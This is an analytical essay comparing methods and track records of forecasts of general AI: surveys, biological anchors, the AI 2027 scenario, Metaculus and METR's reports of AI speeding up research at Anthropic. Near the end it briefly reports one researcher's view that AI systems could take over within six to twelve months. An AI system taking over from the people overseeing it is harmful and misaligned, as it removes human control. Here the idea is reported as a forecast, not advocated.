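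Steve Newman argued from this, in his Second Thoughts essay on the paradox of AI progress (about 2023), that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve them. A car has to stay in its lane before it can go out on the road and encounter windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to encounter fire engines at an emergency. Nobody that Newman knew of had predicted that people would put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars to disrupt them, or that one of the cars would stop in wet concrete. Similarly, in cancer research, drugs that worked for one patient failed for another, and researchers learned that cancer is many diseases.

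Hidden requirements can make forecasts too optimistic. Suppose engineers know of 100 unsolved problems and solve 10 a year, so they expect to finish in ten years. If every 10 solutions expose 8 new problems, the list shrinks by only 2 a year.

| Year | Problems solved so far | Problems still on the list | Years left, judging by the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 8 |
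| 20 | 200 | 60 | 6 |
| 40 | 400 | 20 | 2 |
| 50 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The engineers work at a steady pace, yet the job takes five times as long as they first thought. If every 10 solutions exposed more than 10 new problems, the list of unsolved problems would grow as they worked. A better forecast would divide the length of the list by the rate at which it is shrinking. This requires a dated record of what people thought was missing, which few fields keep.

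Newman applied the argument to AGI and concluded that it was probably decades away. He wrote that the tasks AI had mastered by then needed no context, so someone could do them in the first five minutes of a new job, and that they broke down into pieces a qualified person could finish in a few minutes without going back to revise. He compared success at many such tasks to a tennis champion winning another tournament, which is no reason to expect the champion to win the Tour de France.

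AI has since gained much of what Newman thought it lacked. METR's time horizon has grown from minutes to hours, and nobody programs for hours without going back to revise. METR's tasks are self-contained, so they provide little evidence about AI's ability to use context. But OpenAI's agents now succeed at almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers give them, and those tasks come from a large company's ongoing work. Neither result measures long-term memory, which Newman saw no reason to expect from larger models.

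Sloan goes further in *Winter Garden*. He imagines showing the models of 2026 to the people who wrote the GPT-3 paper in 2020, and has no doubt they would call the models AGI. He may well be right, but Newman's argument would also lead us to expect that reaction. People in 2020 hadn't yet seen a system pass hard exams while failing at other work, so they would have had less reason to require more than exam results before calling a system AGI.

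The new abilities refute a particular list of what AI lacked, but the claim that every such list is incomplete is compatible with almost any amount of progress. Sceptics could make that claim testable by writing down what is missing today and returning to the list in a year. The list could include gaps from METR's November 2026 results, such as designing useful tests of AI and judging philosophical arguments. If models master those and people find few new gaps, the list of requirements for general intelligence has largely stopped growing.

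### Many small advances or a few large ones

Some of the missing requirements might be beyond current methods. In that case, extending a trend won't predict when general intelligence will arrive, because that depends on a discovery. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes two well-known versions of this view. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) but won't be a language model, and Gary Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with something else.

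A field depends on rare discoveries to the extent that its progress is lumpy, meaning that a few large advances account for much of the gain. The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that research on innovation clearly shows that most of the value usually comes from many small innovations, and that computer science and AI have so far been no different. He grants exceptions, such as nuclear weapons. His main concern is whether one team could make a large advance and leap far ahead of everyone else. In Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he calls such a sudden local takeoff unlikely because innovation is usually not that lumpy.

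Eliezer Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself, as evidence against Hanson. In the passage Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky stresses how fast it improved and that it played better despite discarding everything people had learned about Go. He concludes that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM", his word for an abrupt, runaway gain in ability. If a simple method can replace centuries of accumulated knowledge, a few insights may matter more than any number of small refinements.

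Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed using citations to test how lumpy a field's progress is. Larger advances attract more citations, so lumpier progress should produce a more unequal spread. Across most fields the spread has nearly the same shape once each paper's count is divided by its field's average, and Hanson expected machine learning to fit this pattern. He later conceded that the test wouldn't work if citations depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, because every field would then have the same spread however lumpy its progress.

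A reader of Hanson's post raised another difficulty, that small steps in research can produce a sudden jump in results. Many small improvements led to the first nuclear bomb, but none of them on its own added to the explosive yield, which then went from zero to 22 kilotons.

Recent work on language models suggests that the opposite can happen too. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper, estimated that better methods had made training about 20,000 times more efficient over nine years. It attributed about a fifth of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. By this estimate the transformer was important, but most of the gain came from other improvements.

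Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that progress was much more uneven. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all those tested had reduced it by less than a factor of ten combined. By contrast, the transformer itself needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a modest level of prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

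Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the computing budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing network size against data contributed another 3.7. Together, the two make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. That share could be far off, because the extrapolation is very long (their largest transformer had 29 million parameters) and assumes that developers had actually followed the earlier scaling rule.

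If these findings are even roughly right, the record partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. One idea from 2017 produced most of the gain, as Yudkowsky would expect. But its advantage grew with computing, which developers increased about fourfold each year, so the benefit arrived gradually and several companies shared it. A chart of results would look smooth even though few ideas produced them.

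Hanson's view that progress is steady also led to a forecast. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration, and the few experienced researchers he asked roughly agreed. Extrapolating in a straight line from those figures puts human level another 180 to 380 years away. But the researchers were describing the twenty years before AlexNet, so the extrapolation couldn't account for what came after. They also had to guess the total distance, which, by Newman's argument, is probably the least reliable input.

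### If breakthroughs come at random

Suppose AGI does need a breakthrough, and that breakthroughs arrive at random, on average one every nine years. The number in any period then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent random events. Over *t* years, the chance of no breakthrough is e^(−t/9), and the chance of exactly one is (t/9) · e^(−t/9). Over ten years, the chances are 33% for none, 37% for exactly one and 30% for two or more.

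| Period | At least one | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 5 years | 43% | 11% | 2% |
| 10 years | 67% | 30% | 10% |
| 20 years | 89% | 65% | 38% |

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how many breakthroughs it needs. Someone who thinks it needs one should expect AGI within ten years, while someone who thinks it needs three should put the chance of that at only 10%.

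A year without a breakthrough is weak evidence in this model. If the rate is known, it is no evidence, since each year has the same 11% chance of a breakthrough whatever happened before. In practice nobody knows the rate, so a quiet year should shift opinions slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to an average of one breakthrough every 4 years and one every 30. A quiet year has a 78% chance at the faster rate and a 97% chance at the slower one, so it lowers the probability of the faster rate from 50% to 45%. Ten quiet years would lower it to about 10%.

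For the same reason, a flat year on a benchmark chart doesn't show that a field is stuck, and a breakthrough this year doesn't mean another is due soon.

### Alexander's argument from elapsed time

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reaches similar numbers without assuming a rate. He uses Lindy's law, which the same newsletter applied to METR's trend. If the last breakthrough came *T* years ago, the chance of another within the next *x* years is x/(T + x). The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so he gives even odds of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For something as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gives even odds within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five.

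| Chance of at least one within | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random arrivals, one per 9 years | 28% | 43% | 67% | 89% |
| Lindy's law, last one 9 years ago | 25% | 36% | 53% | 69% |
| Lindy's law, last one 16 years ago | 16% | 24% | 38% | 56% |

The two methods are closely related. Someone who thinks breakthroughs arrive at random but considers every order of magnitude equally likely for their rate will get exactly Alexander's formula after seeing one breakthrough *T* years ago. His formula gives lower chances over long periods than a fixed rate does, because the true rate might be very low. Its chances also fall as years pass without a breakthrough. After nine more such years, the chance of a breakthrough in the following ten would fall from 53% to 36% under Lindy's law but stay at 67% under the fixed-rate model.

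Alexander concludes only that even people who are sure language models can't become AGI should see a substantial chance of the necessary breakthrough coming within three to five years. The formula supports that if nine years is the right input.

They are one wait that has not yet ended, counted from an event he chose. Astral Codex Ten lists six landmarks on the way to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in text in 2024. The next table shows the random-arrival model's results using the average gap between landmarks for different selections from this list, with the first landmark dated to 1955.

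| Landmarks counted | Average gap | At least one in 10 years | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1967 and 2010 | 43 years | 21% | 2% |
| All six | 13.8 years | 52% | 16% |
| The four since 2010 | 4.7 years | 88% | 63% |

The estimate ranges from 21% to 88%, depending on which past advances resemble the one AGI needs. If reasoning in text counts, Lindy's law should also start from 2024, which gives even odds of another such advance within about two years. But the jump from the first reasoning models on Epoch AI's index equalled only about nine months of earlier progress, so a sceptic could fairly call it too small to count. Dating deep learning from AlexNet's win in 2012 would change the estimate much less.

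The list also leaves out advances that led elsewhere, because Alexander was looking back from 2026 and chose landmarks on the path to today's language models. A forecaster has to count breakthroughs before knowing which will matter. If only one in three provides something AGI still needs, the average wait for a useful one rises from nine years to 27, and the chance of one within ten years drops from 67% to 31%.

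Alexander anticipates two objections about speed. The first is that later discoveries may be harder to find, but he expects the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI itself, to make up for that. The second is that a new idea can take years to develop, as it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. He replies that most of that time went on building up computing power, which companies now have. If he is wrong and the next idea also takes five years to develop, it has to arrive within five years to matter within ten, which has a 43% chance in the random-arrival model.

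The results of Gundlach and colleagues give his reply some support, since an idea whose advantage grows with computing power could bring gains immediately on today's machines. They also suggest that such an idea might go unnoticed because it may look no better than many ordinary improvements at the small scale where researchers first test ideas.

Finally, Alexander challenges the random-arrival model itself. He thinks companies have little reason to gamble on new methods while bigger language models keep improving. If that improvement stopped, he expects they would try the many proposals they already have, find a workable one within months, and resume their progress. Breakthroughs would then come when companies needed them, so the long gaps between past breakthroughs would be a poor guide to the next wait. Driverless cars give some reason to doubt this, because their developers had plenty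 of money and strong reasons to overcome each obstacle, yet still took years longer than Waymo forecast in 2018.

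## How forecasters have turned trends into dates for general intelligence

Nobody knows whether general intelligence still needs a breakthrough, so most forecasters extend a trend and accept the risk that one is needed. They choose a quantity to extrapolate, a curve for it to follow and the level that would count as general intelligence, though many leave at least one of these choices unstated. Some of their forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

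### A forecast from slow progress

*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) extrapolated from the results of the time and gave AGI no more than a 1–2% chance of arriving within ten years. It defined AGI as the ability to perform any intellectual task a person can. The author argued that if AGI were that close, ground-breaking results would be arriving constantly, but had seen nothing comparable since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. A system that trained on a single game and could then play many others well would have counted as such a result.

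The author thought progress was unlikely to speed up, because AI couldn't do much to accelerate research until it was highly intelligent itself. Excitement about the field was already high, so more money seemed unlikely to raise the pace by orders of magnitude, especially if talented researchers were the scarce resource. The author also rejected the idea that ignorance justifies a guess of 10%. Anyone who gave each of ten unrelated upheavals, such as a nuclear catastrophe or a financial collapse, a 10% chance would have to put the chance of at least one at 65%.

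The apparent lack of breakthroughs since AlphaGo was fairly weak evidence against AGI being near. Suppose that breakthroughs come every two years on average if AGI is near, and every nine years if it isn't. The chance of two and a half years without one is then 29% if AGI is near and 76% if it isn't, which should lower a 10% forecast to about 4%. The rest of the drop had to come from the arguments against a speed-up, which have held up badly. Developers have increased the computing power used for the largest models more than fourfold a year, and METR credits AI with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, although few people would call Anthropic's models AGI. The period also wasn't really without breakthroughs, because the transformer appeared in 2017, which the essay doesn't mention.

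A commenter named Matthew replied that AGI, defined somewhat more narrowly, had at least a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. He expected intelligence to grow with computing power, and predicted that within about a decade AI would do high-school mathematics and write text that readers couldn't reliably tell from a journalist's. Language models have since learned to do high-school mathematics, and readers often can't tell their writing from a journalist's. The essay's forecast runs until late 2028, so it could still turn out right.

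### What researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts asks researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents don't have to name a trend or say whether they expect progress to be linear. The table gives the year by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance of its arrival.

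| Survey | 50% year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Published 2026 | 2042 | 16 |

A forecaster who learned nothing new would move the date later, because every year without AGI rules out the earliest possibilities. The survey's date instead moved 19 years earlier in a decade, and most of that change came after ChatGPT. Researchers must have kept seeing better results than they had expected.

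The 2016 survey showed the same effect of wording as the 2023 one. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's 2023 review of AI forecasts, reports that the median answer for every occupation was 2138, 77 years later than the answer for tasks. The survey also contained smaller contradictions. For example, experts said AI would have a 50% chance of passing one image-recognition test by 2020, but when asked for the chance that it would pass by 2026, they also said 50%.

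Forecasts that can already be checked give a better test. The survey listed 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, and Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023. The 2016 experts had been too early on six and too late on six, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. The 2022 experts, who answered identical questions, did far worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

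Some of those milestones had already been met when the experts were surveyed in 2022. For example, they predicted that an AI would beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the experts had placed four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds sensible instead of working out a date. If they did only that, every predicted date would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, whereas dates they had worked out would have stayed the same unless they had learned something new. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between these outcomes. Guessing this way gives accurate results when progress happens to match the usual guess, so the 2016 survey's accuracy was probably partly luck.

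The experts were also poor at guessing the order in which AI would master tasks. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. In both surveys they expected the video game *Angry Birds* to be among the first tasks mastered, but AI had still not mastered it in 2023. In the 2016 survey they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and in the next survey they expected it in 2037. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its best internal model had solved more than 100 open problems. If those proofs hold up and some meet that standard, AI reached the milestone about 40 years before the first estimate and 11 before the second. Such errors are a serious weakness in a forecast of "every task", because the date depends on the task AI masters last.

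### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, replaced the overall guess with a calculation. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI would probably have to be about as smart as people. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes her method. She estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much computing it would take to train a neural network that does as much. She reduced this requirement each year to allow for better algorithms. Finally, she estimated when someone could afford that much computing, given that it was getting cheaper and AI companies were spending more.

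Nobody knew how much training would be needed, so Cotra used several "anchors" from biology. The largest was all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts it at 10^45 calculations, compared with about 10^23 for GPT-3. Other anchors depended on whether an AI would have to learn from tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. Their weighted average gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052.

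An error in the estimated compute requirement has a limited effect on such a forecast, because the trend is exponential. At the growth Cotra assumed, a requirement ten times larger adds a little under two years. Scott Alexander, in the same review, reports that using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the date.

An error in the growth rate shifts the forecast date more. Cotra expected effective computing, meaning the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 show 10.7-fold annual growth. She came close on spending and chip prices, but expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. The table applies the two growth rates for effective computing, each held constant, to a gap of twelve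 powers of ten, roughly what Alexander has in mind.

| Growth assumed | Per year | Years to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Same, with algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Epoch AI's data | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had written that she spent less time on it than on any other part of her model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition networks, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, equivalent to an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers had been working directly on the narrow problem of image recognition, but could not yet work directly on transformative AI.

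Later research found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Gundlach and colleagues' work on the transformer suggests that this is because some improvements help more as computing power grows, so their benefits look modest in small networks.

The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist had noticed at the time how much depended on this lightly researched number. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that should have been ranges. Cotra's distribution put less than 10% probability on dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

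Corrected versions of the calculation give much earlier dates. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a near vindication of Cotra's method because 2030 agrees with current opinion. But current opinion is also a forecast, and neither can be confirmed yet because AGI hasn't arrived.

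A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had almost no choice of rate, because the study she used was the only one of its kind that tried to measure what she needed. The reader answered that Cotra had changed about five other things in 2022, when she moved her own median to 2040, so the model could have produced an earlier date. Neither can prove their claim, but the exchange shows how hard it is to judge a calculation with many adjustable inputs by its result alone.

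### AI 2027 and the shrinking doubling time

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent forecast, is a story in which AI companies automate their own programming early in 2027, then their research, and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year. Readers often took it for their median, which can fall later because possible delays stretch over decades. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and the team kept the date partly to avoid the trouble of changing it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another author, says they included so much detail to give people specific claims to check, accepting that it made the story as a whole less likely.

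One of the models behind the story extends METR's time horizon to the point where AI can replace the best programmers. In its superexponential version, each doubling takes a fixed fraction α less time than the last:

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

Here H₀ is the horizon today, T₀ is the length of the next doubling and *t* is the time from now. The forecast used an α of 10%. As α approaches zero, the formula approaches ordinary exponential growth. With any positive α, the horizon becomes infinite after a time T₀/α.

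The forecasters had two main reasons to expect each doubling of AI's time horizon to take less time than the last. First, an AI that can work for a month has probably learned most of the skills it needs to work for a year, such as planning and noticing its own mistakes, so later doublings should require fewer new abilities. Second, they argued that an AI able to match people at everything would have an infinite horizon, because it wouldn't fall behind at any task length, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

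Critics objected that the assumed shape of the curve determines the forecast date almost regardless of the data. The next table shows why, assuming that the next doubling takes four months and that the target is a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 67 months | 33 months |
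| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |
| 1 millisecond | 131 months | 39 months |

On the accelerating path, assuming that today's horizon is one second rather than one hour delays the target by only nine months. The forecast depends more on α, which nobody has measured. Starting from one hour, an α of 5% puts the target 34 months away, and an α of 15% puts it 22 months away. The authors replied that their models' updated medians were 2029 and 2030, well after the story's date, and invited the critics to publish something better.

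METR's later results don't clearly support either side. The horizon doubled about every 83 days from Claude 3 Opus to o1, in 2024, and about every 102 days from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the later doubling time would have been about 56 days. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain, though, that the true doubling time could be as short as 64 days. The faster pace since 2024 looks more like a one-time speedup than a steady shortening of the doubling time, but the reasons for expecting shorter doublings apply mainly to task lengths that AI is only now reaching.

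In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own story's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they put it at about 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. The table stretches the story's timeline, starting from its publication in April 2025, to match each pace.

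| Pace | Programming automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| As written | start of 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

Misjudging the pace by a third therefore moved the end of the scenario by only a year and a half. Lifland and Kokotajlo warn that growth in computing and staff may slow, which would delay the end further unless AI sped up research enough to compensate.

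### Why dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026

The AI 2027 team has moved its dates in both directions. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 that July, after corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In December, the team published a replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It moved the median for full automation of coding three to five years later, mostly because it better represented how AI speeds up research. By January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI was 2035. 80,000 Hours reports that the first model had left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and that including it made the team's forecast one or two years later.

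Other forecasters revised their dates in a similar way. On Metaculus, the forecast date for the stricter of its two AGI questions moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, so the expected wait grew from six and a half years to almost eight.

According to 80,000 Hours, reasoning models had made people too hopeful at the start of that year. They expected skills learned on mathematics and code to carry over to work that a computer can't check, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but this mostly didn't happen. Toby Ord estimated that more than two-thirds of the gain in performance came from letting models think longer. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but there weren't enough chips to increase it to a hundred minutes for everyday use. He also estimated that reinforcement learning might be only a millionth as efficient as pretraining, because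 a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right.

The pessimists treated one source of progress as the whole trend. Costs also fell faster than they expected. OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, and a year later it got the same result for $11 a question. Epoch AI replied to Ord that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, and that his estimate for reinforcement learning was based on little data from early models. Companies also kept finding other things to improve, including training data and the software around the model.

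Forecasters began moving their dates earlier again in the first weeks of 2026. On the same day in February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and each company said its model had helped to build itself. Programmers found that coding agents had become reliable enough to use. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. They count an automated coder as having arrived when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

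Epoch AI's index rose at much the same rate while forecasters moved their dates for AGI two years later and then back again. 80,000 Hours suggests that steady progress may have made the models useful enough for many people to adopt them at once, and that these people then concluded AI had sped up. If so, the index was a better guide to the pace of progress than the mood was. It didn't show when AGI would arrive, but its steady rise gave no reason for either change in the forecasts.

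Metaculus forecasts had swung more widely before. The date for its easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again, and dropped steeply in April 2022, when Google described its language model PaLM. Alexander notes that PaLM mainly confirmed scaling laws that forecasters could already have read about. Metaculus forecasts still beat a simple statistical rule on yes-or-no questions about AI, though by a smaller margin than on questions in general.

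### After METR's November report

The largest revision came in November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

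Their new forecast uses two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance of this happening before 2029. Now all the authors expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The second is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work. They give a 35–65% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

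The team reached these views after trying several extrapolations. "Research taste" in the table is the skill of choosing which ideas are worth testing.

| What they extended | Shape | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent pace | Linear | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's reports of their own productivity | Exponential | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Trend in the shares | late 2027 |
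| Extra speed-up per point on the capability index | Linear rise in the factor | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, matched to METR's estimate | Feedback | February 2027 |

The exponential gives the latest date and one of the straight lines gives July 2027, so you can infer little from a curve's label without knowing what the curve measures. Only the full model includes the further acceleration that automation would cause. When the team also required the full model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, it gave a later date.

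That last method is the least reliable. It keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, which assumes that both the estimate and the model's structure are right. The model had given that result less than a 4% chance, which is a reason to doubt at least one of them. The team concedes that the model was wrong and that they couldn't establish why. The estimate is also uncertain, as METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

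The two checks on *AI 2027* also give different results. Benchmarks and other measures were at 75% of the story's pace in July, while the speed-up of research was ahead of that pace in November. AI may help researchers more than its scores suggest, or METR's estimate may be too high. Ramez Naam finds that OpenAI's agents improved far less on real research tasks between June and October than the original story projected, which suggests slower progress.

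In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's doubling in the pace of AI progress to estimate how much AI multiplies researchers' labour. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so she reasons that algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps up to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so AI must be multiplying labour by four to nine. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which raises her estimate to about ten.

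This ninefold gain in labour is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. But those polls are weak evidence, and the ninefold figure depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, a threefold speed-up in algorithms would take only about a fivefold gain in labour. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her 2020 calculation had pointed to 2052.

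Not everyone revised their forecasts as much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks forecasters should have made much of this revision months earlier, when the companies described their progress, and that some are now overreacting. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks progress is on course to become very rapid very soon and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. METR's second report, by Kinniment and colleagues, came out after the AI 2027 team's update. According to Newsroom America, it found that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, which bears directly on research taste.

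### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

In an 80,000 Hours article updated in October 2026, Benjamin Todd puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. He extends METR's trend to month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later, but doesn't expect it to continue indefinitely. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced chip production capacity, so after one more doubling their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can build factories. He argues that either AI reaches AGI by around 2030 or progress slows considerably. That would make the chance of AGI in a given year highest while investment is growing fastest, whereas a model in which AGI arrives at random would spread the chance more evenly across years.

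Todd has publicly reported one of his own forecasting errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected scores to rise steadily along an S-curve, but models had nearly mastered the set by September 2026, making four years of the predicted progress in about one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a much later date for AGI, a median of 2050. The figure is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, so it isn't the year by which the panel sees an even chance. For example, a forecaster with that median who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 would give it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and would reach an even chance some time later.

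The institute's demanding definition can't explain why its panel's forecast is so far from the AI 2027 team's. A system that outperformed top experts at virtually all tasks would meet most of the institute's requirements, and the team gives such a system up to a 65% chance of arriving within about a year. The panel answered before METR's November report, which may explain some of the gap, but the main disagreement is probably about how the pace of progress will change. The AI 2027 team expects AI to speed up its own development, while a date of 2050 makes sense only if progress slows or the remaining tasks prove much harder than those AI has already mastered.

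### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Trend | Shape | Finish line | Date given | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thoughts on short timelines*, 2018 | Major AI results | Slow and steady | Any intellectual task a person can do | 1–2% chance by late 2028 | Open, but AI improved much faster than expected |
| AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2026 | Experts' judgment | Not stated | Every task, better and cheaper | 2061, then 2059, 2047 and 2042 | The 2022 survey was late on all nine milestones reached by 2023 |
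| Biological anchors, 2020 | Effective computing | Roughly exponential | Computing to train a brain-like network | 2052 | Algorithms improved far faster; a related model with newer data gives 2030 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | Superexponential | Superintelligence | 2027 as the likeliest year | About 75% of the predicted pace by July 2026 |
| Metaculus, stricter question | Pooled judgment | Not stated | General AI, including robotic skill | July 2031, then November 2033 | Open |
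| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Experts' judgment | Not stated | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in non-physical work | 2050, if by 2100 | Open |
| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | Time horizon, revenue and computing | Exponential, slowing around 2030 | Almost all cognitive tasks | Better than even by 2035 | Open; its author's 2025 mathematics forecast was far too slow |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Speed of research at Anthropic | Several, including feedback | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Open |
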